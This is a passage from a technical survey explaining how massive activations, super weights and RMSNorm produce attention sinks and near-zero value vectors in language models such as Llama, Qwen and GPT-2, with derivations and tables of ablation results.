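$$\frac{y}{t^2} \to \sum_j c_j\,\frac{w_j}{\lVert w_j\rVert}, \qquad c_j = \begin{cases} g_{ji}\,u_{ji}\,\lVert w_j\rVert & \text{if } g_{ji} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

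where $g_{ji}$ and $u_{ji}$ are the weights from channel $i$ to unit $j$. The proof follows the block step by step. The gate number of unit $j$ is $t g_{ji}$ plus a constant. If $g_{ji}$ is positive, SiLU passes it nearly unchanged for large $t$, and if $g_{ji}$ is negative, SiLU drives it to zero. The up number is $t u_{ji}$ plus another constant. Multiplying the two and dividing by $t^2$ leaves only $g_{ji}u_{ji}$ for the open units, and the down matrix multiplies this by the unit's column. For $t$ going to negative infinity, the units with negative $g_{ji}$ open instead, so the output can look completely different.

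In channel $k$, the limit equals the $i$-th diagonal entry of $U_k$, the matrix of the quadratic form, with the closed units left out. The theorem therefore evaluates the quadratic form along one coordinate axis, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues allow the trigger to be any direction. If both accounts are right about Llama 2 7B, the shared eigenvector should have a large component in that model's gating channel.

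The theorem holds for every input channel, but the weights make channel 894 special. For this channel, unit 1417 alone accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared coefficients $c_j^2$. The predicted output is within about a third of a degree of that unit's column, which already has the shape of the massive activations. Mao and colleagues calculated how concentrated the coefficients are for each of the 2,048 input channels, on a scale from 0 (all units equal) to 9.01 (one unit only). Channel 894 had the highest score, 9.009, and the average was 2.9.

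They also tested the block on random inputs instead of text. They drew the channel values from a heavy-tailed distribution, gave them random signs, and moved the largest number to channel 894. The output had massive activations, but not when they moved the largest number to channel 0 or channel 1742 instead. With heavier tails, which make the largest input larger, the largest output rose from about 40 to about 400. They tried only two control channels, but the scan of the weights covers the rest. In real text, forcing the first token's value in channel 894 far below zero weakens the attention sink in the next layer.

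The researchers found a gating channel in all six models (layers count from 1, channels and columns from 0):

| Model | Layer | Gating channel | Sign | Main columns of the down matrix | Cosine before and after SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 894 | + | 1417 | 0.86 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 310 | + | 10411, 7890 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 | 1395 | − | 5601, 3295, 3750 | 0.23 |
| QwQ 32B | 5 | 4626 | − | 11696, 1368 | 0.30 |
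| Ministral 3 3B | 3 | 2 | − | 0, 2 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B (a Llama model) | 2 | 717 | + | 2427, 198 | 0.92 |

A minus sign means the channel triggers the spike when its value is strongly negative. In models with several main columns, the columns have similar shapes and large entries in the same few output channels, so their sum still looks like massive activations. The table lists only columns whose cosine with the block's actual output on first tokens exceeds 0.9 in absolute value. This alignment suggests that the theorem, which describes a limit, is also useful at the moderate values that occur in practice.

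The evidence for a single gating channel is weaker outside Llama 3.2 1B. In the other models, Mao and colleagues identified the gating channel as the one whose input differs most between first and second tokens. In QwQ 32B, several of the channels with the largest differences already carried massive activations from earlier layers, so they chose the first one that did not. They acknowledge that explaining a few models may require several gating channels, which would bring the account closer to a general trigger direction.

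### Super weights

One of the two main columns in Llama 2 7B is column 7890. The column's entry in spike channel 2533 had already been identified by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* as a super weight, their term for a single weight whose removal ruins a model. All the super weights they found were in the down matrices of feed-forward blocks, mostly in early layers.

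Their explanation uses the last step of the block. If one unit's value $z_j$ is far larger than the others, and its column has an unusually large entry in channel $k$, then the sum for that channel is almost entirely one product:

$$y_k \approx z_j\, w_{kj}$$

A single input is therefore enough to find the weight. The largest value entering the down matrix identifies the weight's column, and the largest value leaving the matrix identifies its channel. Yu and colleagues then removed the weight and repeated the search until the largest activations had shrunk.

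In the original Llama 7B, setting the one super weight to zero reduced the massive activation by 75%. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other large weights instead, some larger than the super weight, left accuracy at 69.2% and perplexity at 6.08.

Losing the massive activation causes only part of the damage from removing the super weight. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation to its original value, accuracy recovered to only about 50%, and perplexity was still 721. The weight multiplies its unit's value for every token, so removing it can also disrupt tokens without massive activations.

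The positions of super weights are consistent with single columns producing several spikes at once. Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model, has six super weights, three in one column in layer 3 and three in one column in layer 5. Both columns write to the same three channels, 525, 1113 and 1693. In OLMo 1B, two columns write to one channel.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, checked whether the weight positions that produce the largest activation spikes depend on the input. In OLMo 1B, the same nine positions produced them for all 1,000 text samples. Zeroing published super weights in five models raised perplexity by orders of magnitude in each, including from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo 7B.

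In five other models, they chose the weights by size alone, and removing them had no measurable effect. They conclude that removing super weights doesn't damage every model. But this second test selected weights differently, so it doesn't show that those models have no super weights. The product formula predicts that removing weights chosen by size alone can have little effect, since a large weight matters only if its unit also has a large value.

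The effect of a super weight also depends on the rest of its matrix. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) describes attempts to use simpler matrices to approximate the down matrix that contains Llama 2 7B's super weight. The approximation had to reproduce the super weight accurately to recover the activation outliers, but that alone was not enough.

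### Massive weights

A super weight determines what one of these units writes. Oh and colleagues studied the weights that determine what triggers the unit. They call these massive weights and define them as the gate and up rows of the units with the largest intermediate values when the input is the opening marker.

In Llama 3 8B, the massive weights of the top five units make up 0.0005% of the model's parameters. Oh and colleagues set these to zero in one test. In another, they kept them and set all the other gate and up weights in the same layer to zero. The table gives average perplexity over three text collections and average accuracy on five tests:

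| Model | Perplexity, intact | Top five units removed | Only top five kept | Accuracy, intact | Top five units removed | Only top five kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.2 | 122.7 | 21.0 | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.4 | 7,707 | 6.9 | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.6 | 1,135 | 5.8 | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

Keeping only five units did much less harm than removing those five, although it zeroed thousands of times as many weights. In the 8B model, this block seems to contribute to test performance mostly by producing the spike. The larger models depend more on the block's other units. Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters nearly regained their original accuracy with a single unit in this layer, but those with 70 billion or more needed about 30.

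Each layer of Mixtral 8x7B has eight feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router normally sends each token to two of them. In the layer where massive activations begin, the router assigned the opening marker almost entirely to one expert, so the choice of expert can also be part of the mechanism.

### The role of RMSNorm before the block

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the amplification to the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block. In Qwen3 4B, the RMSNorm's output vector for the first token is about as long as those for other tokens before layer 7. In layer 7, it becomes much longer than the others, and massive activations appear.

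Since rescaling gives every vector the same length, the difference must come from the learned factors for each coordinate. Shi and colleagues found that, at layer 7, the first token's normalized vector is unusually concentrated in the coordinates with the largest factors. If the factor at a gating channel is four times larger, so is the channel's value, and by the quadratic formula the spike is 16 times larger.

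Shi and colleagues removed the RMSNorm and the feed-forward block from that layer, one at a time. Without the RMSNorm, the massive activation still appeared and persisted, but it was much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, raised values still appeared in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones. They conclude that the feed-forward block generates and sustains the massive activation, while the RMSNorm controls its size. But removing the whole RMSNorm eliminates both the rescaling and the learned factors, so the test doesn't show which of them matters.

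This account is consistent with the others. Sun, Canziani and colleagues include the learned factor of each coordinate in the gate and up matrices, so it is part of their shared direction. Mao and colleagues measure the gating channel after the factor is applied, so their value of 8.8 already includes it.

Papers disagree about where massive activations start in some models. Shi and colleagues place the start in layer 7 of Qwen3 8B, as do Sun, Canziani and colleagues. But Shi and colleagues place it in layer 6 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 of its instruction-tuned version, while Oh and colleagues found it in layer 2 of Llama 3 8B, and Mao and colleagues in layer 2 of the DeepSeek model derived from Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama 3.1, the first token's vector continues to grow after the layer Shi and colleagues name, so their figure may depend on how they define the start.

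### What the accounts share and what they leave open

These accounts describe parts of the same process. The first token enters an early feed-forward block with a large component along a direction fixed by the model's weights. The learned factors of RMSNorm can strengthen this component before it reaches the block's intermediate units. A few of those units respond strongly, and their columns in the down matrix have large entries in the spike channels, so the block's output there is massive. The quadratic amplifier and the gating channel describe the input direction, massive weights are the rows that detect it, and super weights are the largest entries of the columns that write the result.

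The causal evidence for this process is strong because random numbers can trigger it and removing a single weight can largely disable it. But the studies of trained weights don't explain why training produces these units. Mao and colleagues explicitly leave open why a particular channel becomes the gating channel.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, may partly explain why the gate and up rows are parallel. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that the two sets of rows become steadily more aligned during training, and attributes this to weight decay. For a given total squared length of the two rows, the product of their dot products with an input is largest when both point along that input. Parallel rows therefore produce a large value with the smallest weight decay penalty. This explains the form of the amplifier, but not why the model benefits from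 such a large value.

The squared growth also depends on a gate without an upper limit. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that a model develops smaller outliers when a sigmoid, which cannot exceed 1, replaces the gate function. But a multiplicative gate isn't necessary for massive activations. GPT-2 uses an ordinary two-layer feed-forward block and still has them, as did a model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained from scratch with that design.

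## How normalization turns massive activations into keys that attract attention

After the step-up block, a sink token's residual vector contains two or three very large numbers and thousands of ordinary ones. RMSNorm keeps only the vector's direction, which is almost the same for every sink token in a model, so an attention head can give them all nearly the same key.

### From a huge vector to a sparse one

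No coordinate of a vector $h$ can exceed the vector's length, so each coordinate $\tilde h_i$ has a fixed limit after RMSNorm:

$$|\tilde h_i| = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{|h_i|}{\lVert h \rVert} \le \sqrt{d}$$

In Llama 2 7B, with 4,096 coordinates, the limit is 64. A coordinate reaches it only if all the others are zero.

The two largest activations in this model average 2,556.8 and −1,507.0. A vector with these two values has a length of about 2,968, and thousands of coordinates near 0.2 add almost nothing to it. RMSNorm therefore multiplies everything by 64/2,968, or about 0.0216. Before the learned factors, the result is:

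| Coordinate | In the residual stream | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| First spike channel | 2,556.8 | 55.1 |
| Second spike channel | −1,507.0 | −32.5 |
| Ordinary channel | 0.2 | 0.004 |

RMSNorm gives every vector a squared length of 4,096, and the sink token's two spike channels now hold nearly all of it. Even an activation of 157, the fifth largest that Sun, Chen and colleagues recorded in one layer of this model, would shrink to 3.4 if it belonged to the same token. An ordinary token spreads the same total over many channels, so its typical coordinate is roughly a hundred times larger than the sink token's. The sink token's meaning is still in the residual stream, but later blocks receive very little of it.

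Sun, Chen and colleagues plotted these steps for layer 3 of Llama 2 7B, the first layer after the massive activations appear. After normalization, the vectors for the first token and the first period each had two distinct non-zero entries. Microsoft's Phi-2 showed the same pattern, although it uses the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. With the Llama values above, that average would be about 0.26, so subtracting it would make little difference.

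### One vector for every sink token

By the quadratic formula, the step-up block writes about $\lambda_k (s\cdot x)^2$ into spike channel $k$. If the spikes dominate the vector, the squared projection cancels when RMSNorm divides by the length:

$$\tilde h_k \approx \sqrt{d}\,\frac{\lambda_k}{\sqrt{\sum_l \lambda_l^2}}$$

Only the eigenvalues remain, and they come from the model's weights. It no longer matters how strongly a token triggered the step-up block.

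For example, in the two sink tokens of Llama 2 7B, RMSNorm turns the smaller pair of activations, 802 and 477, into 55.0 and 32.7 in absolute value, within 1% of the entries in the table.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared the vectors of different spike tokens in the same model. The vectors pointed in various directions before the step-up block, but their cosine similarities were close to 1 after it. The tokens still differ in their ordinary channels, but those channels contribute little to the vectors after normalization.

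The vector also changes little with depth, since later blocks add only small amounts to the spike channels. Su and colleagues compared normalized vectors from different layers and found that the sink token's vectors were similar even in distant layers, while another token's were similar only in adjacent ones. Shi and colleagues argue that this stability makes representations less diverse and constrains later attention. However, it directly constrains only the sink token's own vector, and it affects other tokens only through their attention to the sink.

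Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe massive activations as implicit parameters. The model computes them anew for each prompt but gets almost the same vector every time, as if the vector were stored in its weights.

### A key built from a few rows

A head's key is the token's normalized vector multiplied by the key matrix $W_K$. This product is a sum of the matrix's rows, each weighted by one coordinate of the vector. If $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the rows for the two spike channels, including the learned factors of RMSNorm, the sink key in Llama 2 7B is approximately

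$$k_s \approx 55.1\, r_a - 32.5\, r_b$$

The other 4,094 rows have weights near zero, so the prompt and the identity of the sink token have little influence on the key. RoPE then rotates the key according to the token's position. This rotation is always the same for the first token, but for a period it depends on where the period appears in the text.

Keys in this model have 128 dimensions per head, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the sink keys usually occupy only one or two of them. The formula predicts one, because the two rows always combine in the same proportion. The keys of ordinary tokens occupy a much larger region, so a head can separate the two groups. In models the researchers trained from scratch, larger heads formed more sinks.

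All heads in a layer receive the same sparse vector, but only some attend mostly to the sink. Each head has its own rows $r_a$ and $r_b$ and its own queries. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, a head has a sink when the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the sink key than to the ordinary keys. In other heads, the queries lie at least as close to the ordinary keys, so attention depends more on what the tokens mean.

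They illustrate this with one head of each kind, using t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a flat map so that near neighbours stay together. In the sink head, the sink keys are closer to the queries than the other keys are. In the other head, both groups of keys are about equally far away. This is weak evidence on its own, since t-SNE distorts larger distances and the plots cover only two heads. Distance is also not what attention uses. The squared distance between a query and a key is

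$$\lVert q - k\rVert^2 = \lVert q\rVert^2 + \lVert k\rVert^2 - 2\,q\cdot k$$

so a short key can be close to a query without having a high dot product with it.

### Direction, not length

Gu and colleagues separated the two influences in Llama 3 8B by writing the dot product as

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert\,\cos\theta_{ij}$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the query and the key. A sink key could get high scores because it is long or because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries. They found that the first token's key was much shorter than the average of the others, even though its residual vector was far longer. The product of the two lengths was therefore relatively small. The cosine was much larger than for other keys, and this produced the high score.

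A short key can get a higher attention score than a longer one if its direction is closer to the query's. As an invented example, suppose a head has 128 dimensions, so it divides dot products by $\sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$, and a query has length 16. An ordinary key of length 16 at a right angle to the query scores 0. A sink key of length 8 whose cosine with the query is 0.6 scores 16 × 8 × 0.6 / 11.3, or about 6.8.

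Apart from the learned factors, the two tokens' normalized vectors have similar lengths before they reach the key matrix, so the matrix must shrink the sink token's vector more than others. In the formula for $k_s$, this means that the rows for the spike channels either are short or partly cancel each other. The value matrix shrinks the same vector in a similar way, which is why the sink's value can also be small.

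*SinkRouter* (2026), which describes a method for faster text generation, also reports that the opening marker's keys are shorter than those of meaningful tokens, and infers that queries must be aligned with them. In a two-dimensional projection of the key vectors, the marker's keys cluster tightly near the average of all keys. Su and colleagues cite KeyDiff, a method for deciding which keys to keep in memory, for the finding that sink keys are nearly perpendicular to the average key. These findings are compatible because a short key can be close to the average key and still perpendicular to it, and the projection leaves out most of the dimensions.

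*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes a stronger separation in standard models, where queries cluster near the first token's key and the keys of later tokens lie away from it. This agrees with measurements by Sun, Chen and colleagues, who found that scores averaged over the heads of a layer were only slightly positive for sink tokens and mostly negative for other tokens. A sink token can therefore receive the most attention with a modest score, as long as the other scores are low enough. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* found no special position for the first token's key in two kinds of model that handle sinks differently, one with a dedicated sink and one with gated attention.

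The same paper argues that the separation compresses the differences between the remaining tokens' scores, making it harder for softmax to distinguish among them. This argument works only if the separation also brings the scores of ordinary tokens closer together. Moving all ordinary keys away from the queries by the same amount would not have this effect, because the ratio between the weights of two ordinary tokens depends only on the difference between their scores, whatever the sink's score is.

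Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, also describe the sink key as short and well aligned with the queries, but they attribute its advantage to RoPE. They say RoPE biases attention toward the first key by leaving it unrotated. But RoPE scores depend on position only through the distance between the query and the key, so adding 100 to every position number would rotate the first key and leave all scores unchanged. The experiment by Kiya and colleagues also counts against this explanation, since changing the first key's rotation hardly weakened the sink in the models where it was strong.

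Ruscio and colleagues also suggest that a short key keeps the sink token from dominating the head's output. But key length affects the output only through the attention weights, and the sink's weights are high.

RoPE still limits which keys can consistently attract attention. It rotates pairs of coordinates at different speeds, so the angle between a query and the first token's key changes with the distance between them. For the attention score to stay high at every distance, the query and key presumably have to align mostly in the pairs that rotate slowly.

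### How large the logit gap must be

The softmax formula determines how much better than the others the sink key must score. Suppose that a query has the same score for $n$ ordinary tokens and a score higher by $g$ for the sink. The sink's attention weight is then

$$a = \frac{e^g}{e^g + n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} + \ln n$$

For 90% of the attention, the first term is $\ln 9$, or 2.2. With 99 competing keys, the second term is 4.6, so the gap must be 6.8. With 999, the gap must be 9.1.

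| Equal competitors | Gap for 50% | Gap for 90% | Gap for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| 999 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| 99,999 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 16.1 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of competitors adds 2.3 to the required gap. If the gap stays at 6.8 while the competitors increase from 99 to 999, the sink's share falls from 90% to 47%. A sink with a constant score should therefore weaken in longer texts, and Gu and colleagues found that the sink ratio tends to fall as sequences get longer. The decline was clearer when they set a higher attention threshold for counting a head.

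In practice, competing tokens have different scores. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, those above the average raise the competitors' total weight more than those below it lower it, so the sink needs a larger lead over the average. If the competitors' scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the required lead over their mean rises by about $\sigma^2/2$. With 99 competitors and a standard deviation of 2, the sink needs a lead of about 8.8 instead of 6.8.

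This matters for the measure that Guo and colleagues use to follow sinks. For each query, they subtract the average score of the other tokens from the sink's score, and then average the result over queries:

$$\Delta = \operatorname*{mean}_i\left[\,q_i\cdot k_s - \operatorname*{mean}_j\,(q_i\cdot k_j)\right]$$

Two heads can have the same $\Delta$ but give the sink different amounts of attention if the other scores are more spread out in one of them.

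### Nearly the same score from every query

Even when a key is constant, its score can vary because every token has its own query. Guo and colleagues tested how much the score varies in OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They added one of 128 randomly chosen tokens to the end of the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." In layer 24, they recorded the scores that each added token's query gave to all the tokens. OLMo has no opening marker, and the sinks in this text are the first token and the period.

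The scores for the two sink tokens varied much less than those for other tokens, across all test tokens and heads in the layer. Guo and colleagues call this sink-logits concentration. They proved that, in a simplified model of attention, the training loss is at a minimum when all the relevant queries produce the same score for the sink. The proof doesn't show that a large language model must reach such a state.

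The design of the test helps explain the result. The text before the added token was always the same, and the causal mask prevents later tokens from changing earlier keys. Within a head, the key of "warm" was therefore just as constant as the sink key, and only the queries varied. A query can be written as the average query $\bar q$ plus an individual part $e_i$, which gives

$$q_i \cdot k_s = \bar q \cdot k_s + e_i \cdot k_s$$

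For the score to be high and nearly constant, the average query must align well with the sink key, and individual queries' differences from that average must have little effect on the score. A short key helps with the second condition, since halving its length halves the variation these differences cause. The low variance may partly reflect the sink key's length, but the measurement does not separate length from direction, and it covers only one layer and one short text.

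The sink's nearly constant score works like a threshold. In the example with 99 equal competitors and a gap of 6.8, an additional token would need a score about 2.3 above the sink's to take 90% of the attention. A head can therefore keep most of its attention on the sink until a query matches some earlier token unusually well.

Gu and colleagues compare the sink key to a bias, a learned constant that a network adds regardless of the input. When they trained small models with an extra learned key in each head, the sink moved from the first token to that key. The model apparently needs a key that its queries can reliably match, but that key doesn't have to belong to a token in the text.

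### GPT-2 uses a bias in its queries

In GPT-2, part of the alignment between the queries and the sink key comes from parameters that Llama lacks. The model adds a learned constant vector to the queries of each head, the query bias $b_Q$, and another to the keys, $b_K$. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the normalized vectors of two tokens, the score before the usual division is

$$(x_iW_Q + b_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K + b_K)$$

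Multiplying this out gives four terms. Two of them do not contain $x_j$, so they raise or lower all of a query's scores equally, and softmax cancels them. The other two are

$$x_iW_Q \cdot x_jW_K \qquad\text{and}\qquad b_Q \cdot x_jW_K$$

The second of these does not depend on the query token. If it is large for some token $j$, it raises every later token's attention score for $j$ by the same amount. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that it was much larger for the first token than for any other token in layers 4 to 11 of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2.

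They traced the reason to the model's learned position vectors. The signal that reaches later layers is approximately $p_1 + F(p_1)$, where $p_1$ is the vector for the first position and $F$ is the first feed-forward block. At the first position, this approximation had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the change that adding $p_1$ makes to the result of the feed-forward step. When they included the first layer's attention and normalization, the median cosine similarity was still 0.76.

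The transformed signal has massive activations in channels 138, 378 and 447, where the query bias multiplied by the key matrix also has unusually large entries. The first position's key therefore points in nearly the same direction as the query bias, while the keys at all other positions point away from it.

To test the causes, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one part of this path at a time. They used 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, drawn equally from film reviews, math word problems and code. The measure is again the first token's share of attention from the second half of the input, which would be about 3.4% if heads spread their attention evenly.

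| Change to the model | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Swap the transformed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 3.5% |
| Make the same swap with the raw position vectors | 55.7% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 28.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 9.9% |
| Zero the key-matrix rows of the three massive channels | 36.7% |
| Zero three random key-matrix rows | 56.3% |

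Both swaps change the output of the first feed-forward block and preserve the size of the component they move. Only swapping the transformed signal removes the sink from the first position, so later layers respond to the feed-forward block's transformation of the position vector, not to the vector itself. The test with the key matrix supports the view that the sink key is a sum of a few rows, since three of the 768 rows produce about a third of the effect.

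None of this accounts for the whole sink, because the first token still received more than seven times an even share of attention with the query biases set to zero. The remaining term, $x_iW_Q \cdot x_jW_K$, must therefore also favour the first token, so the queries share a direction even without the bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components contribute. The result for the feed-forward blocks is harder to interpret, because skipping all of them disrupts much more than the first position's signal.

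Dial (2025), in *The Curious Case of the BOS Token*, changed the massive activation itself instead of the weights applied to it. Increasing channel 447 raised the attention to the first token in 99.9% of the heads and positions in layers 4 to 11, and decreasing it had the opposite effect. LayerNorm reduced this activation by a factor of about 100. Because the normalized vector has a nearly fixed length, increasing one channel mostly turns the vector toward that channel. The experiment therefore changes the direction of the key, as the account of Llama would predict.

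Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that none of the three parts of the GPT-2 circuit is necessary for sinks in general. Many models with strong sinks have no query bias, and they cite work in which sinks form without feed-forward blocks. Sinks can also form without position vectors. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, a small model without positional encoding had a sink ratio of 20.4%, compared with 18.2% for the same design with RoPE.

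This is good evidence against a single circuit at the level of particular weights, though each of these comparisons removes only one part. At a more general level, the mechanism is similar in GPT-2 and Llama. In both, an early feed-forward block gives the first token a few massive activations, normalization leaves a vector that those channels dominate, and the queries align with the resulting key. Llama has no query bias to create this alignment, but Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that its query matrix could create it by reading a feature that is constant across tokens. A method for removing sinks from a trained model may still need to be specific to the architecture, since changing the query bias can only help in a model that has one.

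## Near-zero values and heads that write almost nothing

A head computes a sink token's key and value from the same normalized vector. That vector can produce a strong key and a weak value if the head's value matrix maps the contents of the spike channels to nearly zero.

### Short rows or rows that cancel

Like the key, the value is a sum of matrix rows, each weighted by one coordinate of the normalized vector. If $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the rows of a head's value matrix for the two spike channels of Llama 2 7B, including the learned factors of RMSNorm, the sink's value is approximately

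$$v_s \approx 55.1\, m_a - 32.5\, m_b$$

This sum is short if both rows are short, or if they point the same way and cancel. Full cancellation requires $m_b$ to be about 1.7 times $m_a$. The ratio of the two spike activations hardly changes from text to text, so rows that cancel in one text cancel in all.

If all 4,096 rows had the same length and pointed in random directions, the sink's value would be about as long as an ordinary token's. An ordinary token's value would be about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ times as long as a row, and the sink's would be $\sqrt{55.1^2 + 32.5^2} \approx 64$ times as long. For the sink's value to be a tenth as long as the others, the two rows must be about a tenth of the usual length or cancel each other to the same degree.

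A single head's value matrix can easily map one direction to zero. It turns 4,096 numbers into 128, so at least 3,968 independent input directions produce a value of exactly zero. But the 32 heads of a layer together produce 4,096 numbers, so they need not share any such direction. The sink's normalized vector also stays nearly the same through most layers, so for the sink's values to stay near zero, many value matrices would have to respond weakly to the same direction. Guo and colleagues suggest that the sink's residual vector grows along directions that later value matrices map to zero. Their supporting calculation sets the sink's value to zero from the start, so it assumes this alignment rather than testing it.

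Two sets of measurements bear on whether the rows are short or cancel out, but neither settles it. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's values in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than the average of the other tokens' values, which confirms only that the sum is small. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, sorted directions in the residual stream of Llama 2 models by how strongly the model's final matrix, which turns vectors into next-token scores, responds to them, and called the weakest 5% "dark". In Llama 2 13B, the feed-forward block that creates the opening marker's massive activations writes almost entirely into this dark subspace.

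Cancedda also calculated how strongly the matrices that read the residual stream, including the value matrices, respond to each direction, and found that this varies widely among model components. But the dark subspace of this model has 256 dimensions, and the sink's vector occupies only one direction in it, so a value matrix could respond strongly to the subspace as a whole but not to the sink. A direct test would compare the value matrix's rows for the spike channels with its other rows in each head.

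A value vector can also be near zero without massive activations. In head 31 of the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Guo and colleagues found that the opening marker's value vector was already close to zero, and that periods had shorter value vectors than words. No massive activations exist that early in the network, so the marker's small value must come from its embedding.

### How short the values are

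Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured the value vectors in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B. They divided the length of the first token's value vector by the median length in the same head, which is a reasonable baseline because the other tokens' value vectors have fairly similar lengths. In every model, the median of this ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30. They describe this as 3 to 10 times shorter than usual, but a ratio of 0.05 means 20 times shorter. These lengths do not include the effect of the output matrix, which can change them before the head writes to the residual stream.

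The sink's short value vector also tends to point away from the others. The median cosine between the values of two ordinary tokens was about 0.1 in the Llama and Mistral models and 0.4 in the Gemma models. The median between the sink's value and an ordinary one was about −0.1 to −0.2. Mudarisov and colleagues therefore suggest that the sink subtracts something the ordinary values have in common, so it is not a pure no-op.

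A rough calculation shows that this subtraction could matter within a head. If ordinary values have length 1 and an average cosine of 0.1 with each other, the average of many such values has length about $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.32. If the sink's value has a cosine of −0.15 with each of them, its cosine with their average is −0.15/0.32, or about −0.47. With an attention weight of 0.9 and a length of 0.1, the sink subtracts 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.042 along the direction of that average. The ordinary tokens, with a total weight of 0.1, add about 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.032. The sink could therefore cancel most of this shared component, or even slightly outweigh it. However, the calculation combines medians from many heads as if they came from one, and only experiments that alter the sink's value can show whether the model depends on it.

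The sink is often the largest contributor to a head's output, even though its value vector is short. Mudarisov and colleagues multiplied each token's attention weight by the length of its value vector and recorded, for each head, which source most often had the largest product. It was the sink in about 51% of heads in Gemma 7B and 60% in Llama 3.2 1B. In the other three models, it was neither the sink nor the current token in at least half of the heads.

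This is compatible with heads that write very little. In the earlier example of such a head, the sink contributes a vector of length 0.09. If 99 other tokens share the remaining attention evenly, each contributes only about 0.001.

### A bound on the sink's value

A sink with a short value lets a head write little, but a head could in principle also write little by making longer values cancel. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved that this option nearly disappears when one token takes most of the attention. Suppose that a head gives the sink a weight $a_s$ of at least $1-\varepsilon$, that its output $o$ has a length of at most $\delta$, and that its longest value has length $V$. Then

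$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The proof starts by splitting the output into the sink's contribution and the rest:

$$o = a_s v_s + r, \qquad r = \sum_{j \ne s} a_j v_j$$

The other tokens share a weight of at most $\varepsilon$, and none of their values is longer than $V$, so the length of $r$ is at most $\varepsilon V$. Since $a_s v_s = o - r$, the triangle inequality gives

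$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert v_s\rVert \le a_s \lVert v_s\rVert = \lVert o - r\rVert \le \delta + \varepsilon V$$

Dividing by $1-\varepsilon$ gives the bound. The values and the output must be in the same space, either both before the output matrix or both after it.

For a head that gives the sink 95% of its attention and writes at most a tenth of its longest value, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and $\delta$ is $0.1V$. The sink's value can then have a length of at most $(0.1 + 0.05)V/0.95$, or about $0.16V$. With the same limit on the output, the bound changes quickly with the sink's share of attention:

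| Attention to the sink | Longest possible sink value |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.11 V |
| 95% | 0.16 V |
| 90% | 0.22 V |
| 70% | 0.57 V |
| 50% | No limit below V |

When less than about 55% of a head's attention is on the first token, the bound doesn't require the sink value to be unusually short. For example, a head with 30% of its attention there, which barely passes the usual threshold for the sink ratio, could write very little and still have a sink value of ordinary length.

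The bound also allows a little cancellation. If the output is exactly zero and the sink gets 95% of the attention, the sink's value vector can be up to $0.053V$ long, with the other tokens' contributions cancelling it. The negative cosines that Mudarisov and colleagues measured fit this partial cancellation.

The bound applies only to heads that write little, and some heads with sinks write more. If the sink's value vector has ordinary length, the head adds nearly the same substantial vector at every position, which Fesser and colleagues call a broadcast. They trained a two-layer model to add a transformed copy of one selected token to every position, and it developed a sink whose value vector was about as long as those of the other tokens.

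They found both kinds of sink in DINOv2, an image model. One group, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. The other, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length. The proportions may differ in language models because image models have no causal mask. The median ratios from the five language models suggest that short sink values are typical there, but a median would not reveal a minority of heads that broadcast.

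### Heads that switch with the input

Guo and colleagues call a head dormant when it adds very little to the residual stream and active when it adds a substantial amount. They first studied the difference in a one-layer, one-head model trained on sequences of characters. The next character usually depended only on the current one, but after any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), it repeated the character before the trigger.

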